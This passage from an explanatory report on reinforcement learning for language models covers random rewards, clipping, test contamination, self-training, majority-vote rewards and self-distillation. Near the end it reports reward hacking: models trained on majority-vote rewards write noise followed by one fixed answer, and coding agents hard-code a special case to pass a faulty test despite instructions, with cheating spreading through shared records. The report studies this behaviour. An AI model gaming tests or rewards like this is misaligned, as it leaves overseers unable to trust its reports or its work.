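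When the model has mastered a problem and all eight of its answers are correct, the version that learns from successes imitates all eight, which is pure repetition. GRPO makes no change, because every advantage is zero, and neither does the version that learns from failures, because there are none. If all eight answers are wrong, the version that learns from failures makes every answer the model tried less likely, which is the reverse of a habit. Repetition on mastered problems seems likely to have contributed to the loss of diversity, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this separately.

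With a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on correct answers brought no improvement, while penalizing incorrect answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9%. Both models came from the same family and were already strong at mathematics. Penalties might help less in a model that has few good alternatives to the penalized answers.

Other work suggests that the value of a failure depends on how plausible it is. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during a critical phase of training, each additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning. Failures can also do damage if the model trains on old samples, because training can push the log-probability of a bad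 answer down without limit. This can ruin a model, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. Removing the failures avoids the problem but brings back the limits of learning from successes alone.

### When repetition outweighs reward

Whether an algorithm contains a repetition term depends on the average, over the policy's own samples, of the number that multiplies a − p. If that average is positive, training strengthens what the model does just because the model did it, in addition to any effect of reward.

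| Training method | Average multiplier | Repetition term |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all of the model's own outputs | 1 | Yes, and nothing else |
| Cloning only its successes | The success rate | Yes, alongside selection by reward |
| Policy gradient with a baseline below the average reward | Positive | Yes, alongside selection by reward |
| Policy gradient with the average reward as baseline | 0 | No |
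| Learning only from failures | Minus the failure rate | Reversed |

Cloning other people's outputs is not in the table because it repeats their behavior and not the model's own.

Even where the repetition term exists, it favors no action on average as long as the model trains on fresh, representative samples of its own behavior. It can then outweigh reward only by chance, which is most likely when the actions differ little in quality. Suppose long programs pass 50% of the time and short ones 51%, and the developer again filters 100 samples per round. Selection alone would take about 35 rounds to halve the odds of a long program. With about 50 programs left after filtering, random drift would halve the expected diversity in about the same time. According to a standard approximation from population genetics, a model that starts with 80% long programs would end up writing only long ones in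 about 62% of runs, even though they pass slightly less often.

Chance can also eliminate a much better action if it is rare. If the model writes short programs only 2% of the time and 60% of them pass, a batch of 100 programs has a 30% chance of containing no successful short ones. Refitting to that batch would remove short programs, even though they succeed twice as often as long ones.

Repetition pushes a model toward the action it already takes more often when sampling exaggerates the odds. Developers can cause this by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable outputs even more often. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two actions. If the model favors long programs by 4 to 1, it then samples them at 16 to 1. The filter halves this to 8 to 1, and the next round brings it to 32 to 1. The worse action becomes more common because sampling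 increases its lead faster than the filter reduces it. With these success rates, that happens whenever the odds in favor of long programs start above 2 to 1. Below that, the filter has the larger effect and the model learns to write short programs. Of all these cases, this is the closest to a strong value-free habit, in which a small lead grows because the action is repeated.

The exact cancellation also depends on how the software applies the updates. Training programs commonly take several steps on the same batch and limit how far a token's probability can move, and either practice can treat equally rewarded actions differently.

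## What reinforcement learning strengthens when rewards are random

Suppose a developer stops running the tests and scores each program by flipping a coin. If four of eight programs for the date-sorting task get heads, the training software makes those four more likely and the other four less likely, whether or not any of the programs work.

When rewards are random, the update depends on what the model did and not on how well it did. The same is true of the action prediction error in a value-free habit. Cloning all of a model's own outputs is even more like a habit, but among methods that use a reward, random reward comes closest. However, the habit rule strengthens every action the animal takes, whereas random rewards weaken about as many actions as they strengthen. The expected update to each action is therefore zero, as it is under a constant reward, so any consistent change must have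 another cause.

### A large gain from coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of assigning rewards when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues also used. They used GRPO with 16 attempts at each problem and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained on MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2024 with each type of reward.

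| An attempt earns a reward if | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Its answer matches a particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin comes up heads | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| It puts an answer in the requested box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The wrong answers that earned reward were ones the model itself often gave. Many were close to the right answer, so rewarding them may have favored mostly sound reasoning. Random rewards are a cleaner test because they don't depend on the answer. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 eventually produced gains similar to those from a fair coin. A probability of zero had no effect, because every advantage was then zero.

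By contrast, random rewards generally improved Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

The researchers traced much of the Qwen result to a habit, in the everyday sense, of reasoning in code. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote a Python program and predicted its output without being able to run it. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. This estimate is rough, because the problems the model first answered in words may have been harder to solve with code. Other changes may also have contributed. The model tended to repeat itself,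 and rewarding it only for avoiding repetition improved its accuracy.

Writing code more often helps only a model that uses code well. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Reinforcing its use of code would therefore not be expected to improve its accuracy.

The Qwen model could also improve without any training. Making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. A prompt containing meaningless placeholder Latin raised it to 68.8%, nearly as high as random rewards did. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), adding one example to the prompt raised the same model's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that researchers who say training improves reasoning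 should at least show that it beats prompt changes like these. By that standard, the gain from random rewards is mostly evidence that the original prompt made poor use of the model's existing abilities.

### Does clipping favor what the model already does?

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is *clipping*, which limits how far a token's probability can move during the several steps the software takes on each batch (eight in their experiment). With the usual limit of 20%, a rewarded sample stops raising a token's probability once that probability exceeds 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the batch, and a penalized sample stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

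Suppose a rare token starts with a probability of 0.02, and clipping sets limits 20% below and above that value, at 0.016 and 0.024. Between these limits, random rewards and penalties push the probability up and down equally on average. Above 0.024, rewards stop pushing it up while penalties still push it down, and below 0.016 the reverse happens. Clipping therefore tends to hold the token near its starting point. For a common token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Rewards can always push this token up, but penalties stop pushing it down below 0.68. Shao and colleagues suggest that over many batches, this asymmetry shifts probability toward whatever the model already tends to do, such as starting a Python program.

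Clipping would tend to make a rare token rarer, though perhaps only slightly, despite setting a lower limit on its probability as well as an upper one. In the researchers' formula, the strength of the correction is proportional to the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so a token at 1.25 times its starting probability gets pushed down about 1.7 times as hard as a token at 0.75 times its starting probability gets pushed up.

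When the researchers prevented clipping, random rewards no longer improved accuracy on average. But two of their three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third removed the clipping limit from the software, and its results varied widely, with some runs reaching high accuracy. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still attribute the effect to clipping and warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability.

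Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with closely matching settings and got different results. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. But this ratio ignores direction. Under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, so a much smaller push in a consistent direction could still matter. The improvement in runs without clipping is better evidence against clipping as the explanation.

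*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds to that evidence with a set of experiments in which no token ever moved far enough for clipping to take effect. Five of the 30 runs with random rewards still gained more than ten percentage points. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, although it may make one more likely in some setups.

Clipping seems to make a model's behavior more uniform. In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so a stronger preference for familiar behavior cannot explain all the gains.

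### Had the model seen the test questions?

Another explanation is that the model's earlier training data included the test problems and that random rewards made it more likely to recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports signs of this contamination in Qwen2.5 models. To avoid it, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced lasting improvement on these problems, but random rewards did not.

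Shao and colleagues' own results also support this. On AIME 2025, which was released after the models they tested, the gains from random and other uninformative or wrong rewards mostly disappeared, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage. But small differences on that test are weak evidence because it has only 30 questions.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorized answers inside the network by intervening on its internal activity. It found evidence that middle layers retrieve an answer and later layers adapt to it. But it classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. A question the model had learned to solve would also meet that criterion, so the selection partly assumes that the answers were memorized.

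Contamination cannot account for every gain. Mao and colleagues generated arithmetic word problems from templates and trained OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies from many points in its training. They started from a copy taken early in mid-training, when developers continue text prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. Across eight runs, random rewards raised its accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, and four runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. The model could not have recalled answers to newly generated problems, but it had probably already trained on similar ones, because its mid-training text included them.

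The effect also varied widely across twelve copies from mid-training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than ten.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best run's score on real questions still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Nobody can learn arithmetic from such prompts, so training must have changed how the model used what it already knew. But only 4 of 32 runs improved by more than ten points, and 8 ended at 5% or below. When the researchers also removed the instruction, no run changed by more than ten points. The random tokens differed between the two versions too, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference in results.

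### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times and gets 8 right. With correct rewards and a baseline of 0.5, the correct answers have a combined advantage of 8 × 0.5 = 4. If a stronger model gets 14 right, the baseline is 0.875 and the combined advantage is 14 × 0.125 = 1.75. Random rewards reduce either total to zero on average, so the stronger model loses less useful signal. The random fluctuations are also smaller for the stronger model, which could explain why accurate models train more smoothly.

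This account explains why a strong model might escape damage, but not why it would improve. Under random rewards, the combined advantage of the correct answers averages zero, however many there are. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 correct answers as for 14. Chen and colleagues add that a smaller part of a strong model's loss comes from rewarding wrong answers, but this still doesn't consistently push the model toward right ones.

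The proposal fits the experiments better than it fits the formula. During training on hard AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on a reasoning model's outputs, improved early on. However, these models differ in many ways besides strength, and each trained on its own responses.

Mao and colleagues separated the model that writes the responses from the model that learns from them. They took two copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main text training and one from after the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Each copy wrote four answers to each of 500 questions. The researchers then trained each copy on each set of answers. A coin flip decided whether to reward or penalize each answer, right or wrong, and the result was the same for both copies. The researchers repeated the procedure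 16 times.

The table shows average accuracy before and after training under two ways of reading the answers.

| Wrote the answers | Learned from them | Main scoring | Alternative scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% → 3.1% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

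By the main scoring, the later copy gained more from either set of answers, and its best run reached 80% after training on answers the earlier copy wrote. Differences in the quality of the training answers cannot explain this, so something about the learner must matter. But only one of the researchers' six planned tests remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. It showed that the later copy's accuracy changed more, up or down, when both copies learned from the earlier copy's answers, not that the later copy improved more reliably.

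The result also depends on the scoring method. A model often answered the question and then invented another one, and the main scoring method could take a number from the invented question. The alternative ignored everything after the model began a new question. By that measure, the earlier copy started out much more accurate and random rewards made it worse, while the weaker copy improved. Neither method cleanly separates mathematical ability from the way a model presents its answers, but the reversal undermines the idea that the more accurate model benefits and suggests that some of the apparent gains came from changes in presentation.

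Clipping, familiar test questions and the state of the learner could each contribute in different experiments, but no single explanation covers all these results. The choice of training prompts matters too. Mao and colleagues report that Clay and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics, but when it trained on general chat prompts, it improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

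### Does training with reward only amplify existing abilities?

Shao and colleagues connect their findings to a wider claim that training with reward mainly brings out what a base model could already do, at least at the scale of open research projects. The best-known support comes from Yue and colleagues (2025). As Mao and colleagues summarize it, training improved success within a few attempts, but with many attempts the base model could solve a broader range of problems than the trained model. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model they trained only on correct answers.

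Random rewards provide only limited support for this claim. Gains from random rewards have to come from the model and its prompts, but correct rewards may work differently. With correct rewards, the Qwen model's use of code rose at first, then gradually fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. With random rewards, code use stayed high. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that correct rewards moved a general-purpose Qwen model away from code on logic puzzles, while random rewards had no significant effect on how often it used code.

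Success within many attempts is also a generous measure of what a model can do. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising its success rate from 1% to 90% would make an obvious difference to users, but would only increase that chance from 92% to nearly 100%.

In long tasks, it is hard to distinguish amplifying an ability from creating one. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would produce the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raised the success rate on each step to 90%, the model would complete the proof 12% of the time. Training would have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, which in practice would give it a new ability to complete the proof.

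Rewarding only complete proofs would be useless at first, because the model would almost never earn a reward. Easier problems or partial credit could get learning started. Mao and colleagues report that Clay and colleagues found that rewarding intermediate progress could produce learning where rewarding only the final answer failed. Longer training also helps, because each round samples from the improved model and later rewards can strengthen solutions that the base model would hardly ever have written. The experiments on random rewards used fairly small models and mostly ran for a few hundred updates, so they cannot show how much longer training has added to the strongest models of 2026.

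The starting model still matters a great deal. Mao and colleagues found two copies of OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. One copy evidently had more for reward to strengthen, although the difference didn't show in their accuracy before training.

### How coin flips differ from a habit

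The growth of code reasoning under random rewards looks like a value-free habit. The model already favored code and came to favor it more, even though using it did not make a reward more likely. This comparison is the report's own inference, and it depends on clipping or something else in the update pushing the model in a consistent direction.

Without such a source, random rewards can even weaken a preference that a habit would strengthen. Suppose a model writes long programs with probability 0.8, and an update is equally likely to raise or lower the gap between the two logits by 0.5. The probability becomes either 0.868 or 0.708, which average 0.788. The average falls because a probability of 0.8 has less room to rise than to fall. This calculation covers a single update in a simple case, and Mao and colleagues point out that in general random updates can change average behavior in either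 direction.

A habit should also preserve what reward has taught, as it does in Miller and colleagues' model. Mao and colleagues came close to testing this on OLMo-2, which they trained with correct rewards for 50 steps and then with random rewards for 450. Three of the five runs finished with accuracies of 90.5%, 62% and 54%. The other two reached 90.5% and 78.5% at step 100 but then collapsed to 3% and 1%. The improvement survived random rewards in some runs but not others, and nothing in the results suggests that practice reliably protected it.

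Correct rewards improved performance far more dependably than random ones. OLMo-2 solved 2.5% of the arithmetic problems at the end of its main text training. Correct rewards raised that by an average of 79.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

A model can still learn when many of its rewards are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward. A general-purpose Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%. At 50%, where right answers were no more likely to earn the reward than wrong ones, the Qwen model did not learn.

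## What happens when models learn from their own outputs

Random rewards carry no information about which outputs are good. In self-training, developers train a model on outputs that it or an earlier version of it produced, and the amount of such information depends on how they choose those outputs. They can use everything the model writes, keep only the outputs it rates as good, give it extra information while it learns, or check its work with an outside test. Self-training is closer to a value-free habit when less of the information comes from outside the model.

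### Training on everything the model writes

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own code with almost no outside information. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions with the ordinary prediction rule. They removed empty responses and one-line stubs but never ran the programs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 42.4% of the competition problems in LiveCodeBench v6 before this training and 55.3% after. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points.

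A model trained to copy fresh, representative samples of its own behavior should not change on average, but the researchers deliberately made these samples unrepresentative. They changed the temperature and *truncated* the model's choices, limiting each choice to the most probable tokens.

Suppose only one token is right at some point in a program. The model gives it a probability of 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over 100 wrong tokens. If the software samples only from the ten most probable tokens, the right one makes up 99% of the samples, and training on them moves the model's probability for that token toward 99%. At another point, three different approaches would work and each has a probability of 0.30. Sampling from the top ten removes most of the poor options but keeps all three approaches. This could explain why the model became more accurate without its outputs becoming less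 varied. The share of problems it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger gain than in its single-attempt score.

Developers can also change the original model's sampling temperature without any training. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and the original model never scored above 43.5%. They kept its recommended truncation settings, so the comparison does not cover every alternative to training.

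Whether the programs worked seems to have mattered little. When the researchers sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many became an incoherent mix of languages. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%. The researchers attribute this to how training reshaped the token probabilities, combined with truncation at answer time. But a model that fitted these samples exactly would behave like the original at a higher temperature, which requires no training. The improvement therefore presumably depends on how the network generalizes from the samples, or on the network not fitting them completely.

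In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions lowered its scores on two sets of programming problems by 2.1 and 1.1 points, but raised its scores on two math tests and two science tests by between 1.2 and 5.3 points. Sampling settings may explain part of the difference between these programming results and those of Zhang and colleagues. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8, which turns odds of 4 to 1 between two tokens into 5.7 to 1, while the best run in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of settings used a temperature of 2 with truncation. The two studies also trained different models in different ways, so comparing them does not settle whether the sampling settings caused the difference.

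### Many rounds and model collapse

Zhang and colleagues stopped after one round. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about many rounds in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive or nonsensical text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that collapse happens when each round's data replace the previous data. If developers keep the original data and add each new batch to it, the error stays bounded.

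In the earlier example of genetic drift, refitting to 100 new programs each round halved expected diversity in about 69 rounds. Suppose the developer instead starts with 100 original programs and refits to everything collected so far. The second batch makes up half of the data when it is added, the third a third, and the hundredth only 1%, so each batch can shift the model less than the one before. The total expected loss of diversity is less than 1% over any number of rounds.

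Accumulating data in this way protects against random changes but not against a consistent bias. If the developer samples every batch at a low temperature, the model's most common kind of program keeps becoming more common, because the original programs make up a shrinking share of the data. The increase slows over time.

Researchers have therefore also since studied how to select the data. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) list reliable verification and training on examples of mistakes among the proposed remedies. They consider it an open question how far the findings on model collapse apply to training with reward.

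### The model as its own judge

Lee and Liang's main method filters the outputs without using correct answers, a stronger model or software tests. The model writes eight solutions to each question and then checks each one in three ways:

- It guesses the question from the solution alone, then judges whether its guess matches the real question.
- It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic.
- It judges whether the solution is complete and correct.

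The model runs each check five times and accepts a solution only if it passes all 15 times. Lee and Liang then fine-tune the model on the first accepted solution to each question. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-4B answered correctly on its first attempt.

| Test | Original model | After unfiltered outputs | After self-verified outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (math) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
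| HMMT 2025 (math) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

The headline gains of 16.7 points in math, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in code are sums over two tests, so the average gain per test is half as large.

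Requiring 15 favorable verdicts helps most if the verdicts are independent. If each check independently approves 98% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones, about 74% of correct solutions will pass all 15, compared with 3.5% of wrong ones. But a model that misapplies a theorem when it solves a problem may make the same mistake every time it checks the solution, and repeating the check can't catch an error like that.

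Stricter filtering also leaves less to learn from. When the model wrote only one solution per question and checked it five times, training on the accepted solutions improved its scores across the two math tests less than training on unfiltered ones. But training on every accepted solution, rather than only the first for each question, cut the average gain in math from 8.4 points to 4.9. One explanation Lee and Liang suggest is that this gives too much weight to questions with many accepted solutions, which the model probably already handled well.

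### Rewarding agreement

A model can also judge its answers by vote. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then updates the model using 32 of the answers. The researchers trained on the test questions, but without the correct answers.

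Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Since random rewards can also improve this model, some of the gain may have come from abilities that its original prompt failed to bring out. But a Llama model also improved, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, and random rewards generally helped Llama models little or harmed them.

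Training a model on the most common answers among its own outputs can raise its accuracy without teaching it anything new. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time. On a second question, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, its accuracy rises to 100% on the first and falls to 0% on the second, so its average rises from 30% to 50%.

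Zuo and colleagues found that the trained model was much more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On one set of competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. If learning on one question had no effect on the others, the trained model could have done no better than that vote. What it learned on some questions must therefore have improved its answers to others, and the improved model then produced better votes.

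The researchers also explain why wrong labels do less damage than one might expect. When a model's mistakes are scattered, most of its wrong answers don't match a wrong label either, so they correctly receive no reward. Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were.

But counting correct rewards makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose that, out of 16 answers, three agree on the same wrong answer, two are right, and the other 11 are all different and wrong. The most common answer becomes the label, so the label is wrong, but 11 of the 16 rewards are correct because those 11 wrong answers get no reward. With the average reward as a baseline, each of the three matching answers has an advantage of +0.81 and every other answer has −0.19. The update therefore makes the shared wrong answer more likely and the right answer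 less likely.

More votes would not necessarily make the majority answer more reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by taking too few samples from errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Extra samples reduce only the first kind. The researchers explain that, without outside information, it is generally impossible to tell when the most probable answer is wrong.

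### When agreement replaces correctness

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, in the long run, majority-vote rewards push the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to a question toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. A strong value-free habit similarly amplifies a small early lead, but it does not directly weaken the alternatives, as majority-vote rewards do to answers that disagree with the majority.

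Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched the most common of its 32 answers to each problem. On two of their three training sets, the model's peak performance on unseen tests was about as high as when it was trained with correct answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped toward its maximum at the same time, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

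This strategy earns full reward because every attempt agrees. A network can learn to give the same answer to every question, even if that answer wasn't popular for each question at the start. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model that was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. It worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a physics problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a model that reasoned correctly but answered 0, and shows that accuracy under majority voting improved briefly before falling to nearly zero.

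In these cases, behavior closely tracks a reward that no longer tracks correctness. As with other specification gaming, the examples do not show that the model wanted the reward.

Zuo and colleagues did not see this collapse in their main experiments. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small test sets explain the difference. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Once all the model's answers to a problem agree, every advantage is zero and that problem stops affecting the model. A large training set keeps supplying problems to which the model gives differing answers, so training keeps pushing it toward one answer for every problem.

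To prevent the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues labeled every problem once, using the majority vote of the original model's answers, and kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Some labels were still wrong, but the model could no longer earn reward by changing the majority answer. This suggests that the collapse came from letting the labels change with the model, not from wrong labels alone.

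Two other remedies worked. A small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the training set, showed when to stop training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check candidate answers, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before the model learns from it.

### Extra information in the prompt

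Another kind of self-distillation uses one model in two roles. The student is given only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher is the same network, or a slightly older copy, but its prompt also contains useful information, such as a correct solution or an error message. Training moves the student's probabilities at each token of the attempt toward the teacher's. If this works, the student learns to match the teacher's performance without the extra information.

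Self-distillation methods are appealing because the teacher's probabilities can show which tokens to change, whereas a test result shows only that a program failed. Early studies reported that models learned better with these methods than with GRPO. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two of them in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* and found much weaker evidence of general improvement.

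In one method, SDPO, the teacher receives a successful attempt and feedback from running the program. The original experiment tested the model on the programming problems it had trained on, though with additional test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues set aside half of the problems and trained on the rest for 200 steps. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | SDPO, practiced problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
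|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The gains on practiced problems were real, since the programs passed test cases not used in training. But the gains did not carry over to new problems, and Qwen3-14B wrote fewer distinct solutions after SDPO than after GRPO. Training on one science subject with SDPO also lowered the average score on the other subjects and a tool-use test by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

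The second method, OPSD, gives the teacher a correct solution to a math problem and lets it reason at length before answering, while the student answers with this reasoning mode turned off. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers removed the solution or replaced it with one for another problem. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 19.3% with reasoning turned off. Training raised this to 33.1% with the right solution in the teacher's prompt, 33.2% with an irrelevant one and 44.6% with none. When the teacher's reasoning mode was off too, scores stayed close to 20%. The student had mostly learned to reason at length even in the mode meant for direct answers.

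Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's update with the direction that would most increase reward on new problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-8B on code, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. On math, it was +0.12 for GRPO and close to −0.16 for every version of OPSD. The pattern was less clear in some other models, where the uncertainty was as large as the values.

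These figures describe only a small first step from the original model. OPSD greatly improved Qwen3-8B's direct answers even though its updates pointed away from the policy gradient, so updates that match the gradient poorly can still improve a model. The mismatch undermines the argument that self-distillation works because it approximates a policy gradient.

The kind of information the teacher receives may matter. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the teacher a critique that followed the student's attempt step by step. Average accuracy reached 35.8%, compared with 30.6% when the teacher saw a reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. A reference solution words the steps differently from the student's attempt, so it tends to lower the teacher's probability for the student's correct steps as well as the wrong ones. A step-by-step critique concentrates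 the correction near the error.

However, the test had only 30 problems, and for each measure the researchers reported the score of whichever saved copy of the model did best. A larger model that could see the reference solution wrote the critiques, so the student was not improving on its own. The teachers also had reasoning mode on while the student had it off, so the transfer that Adhinarta and colleagues found could account for much of the advantage over GRPO, but not for the difference between the two kinds of feedback.

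### An outside verifier

The last kind of loop checks outputs against something the model does not control, such as software tests or known answers. The policy gradient and the filter that keeps only passing programs, both described earlier, can work this way.

*Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines an outside verifier with self-comparison. The verifier determines whether training strengthens or weakens an attempt, and the self-comparison determines how strongly to change each token. The software shows the model one of its other solutions that passed and measures how much this shifts the model's probabilities at each token. Tokens with little shift get almost no weight. A token whose shift equals a chosen threshold gets half weight, and one with nine times that shift gets 90%.

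Across five tests of math, programming and multi-step tasks, this method beat GRPO by 8.1% on average. Shan and colleagues also tried five ways of pulling the model directly toward its own verified solutions, and all five did worse than GRPO. Their explanation is that correct solutions may take incompatible routes, so imitating all of them produces a blend that may not match any working solution.

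The programming result needs the same caution as SDPO's, because the model was again tested on problems it had practiced, though with new test cases. The math tests used separate problems, so they are better evidence of general improvement. The comparison with direct imitation still suggests that a model's own solutions can help it learn where to change, as long as an outside result determines the direction of the change.

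### Copying within one context

A language model can repeat earlier behavior without any training, because each token it writes depends on the text already in its context. An *agent*, a model that acts over a series of steps, often has a record of its past actions there. Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that small models tended to choose whichever action appeared most often in the record, even if that action had brought little reward. The largest model they tested mostly avoided this. This copying resembles a value-free habit, but it lasts only as long as the record stays in the context.

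Kara and Ersoy's method uses a similar tendency. Their critic repeats the student's correct steps word for word, which makes the teacher more likely to produce those steps. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, the teacher assigned lower probabilities even to steps the student had got right.

Agents can also copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and no training. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing special cases for particular tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Of the agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted then cheated, compared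 with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Seeing one accepted cheat increased cheating almost as much as seeing three. Among Luna agents told that passing code would be accepted, cheating rose from 44% when they saw no accepted cheat to 96% when they saw one and 100% when they saw three. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it presented the same cheat as a teammate's.

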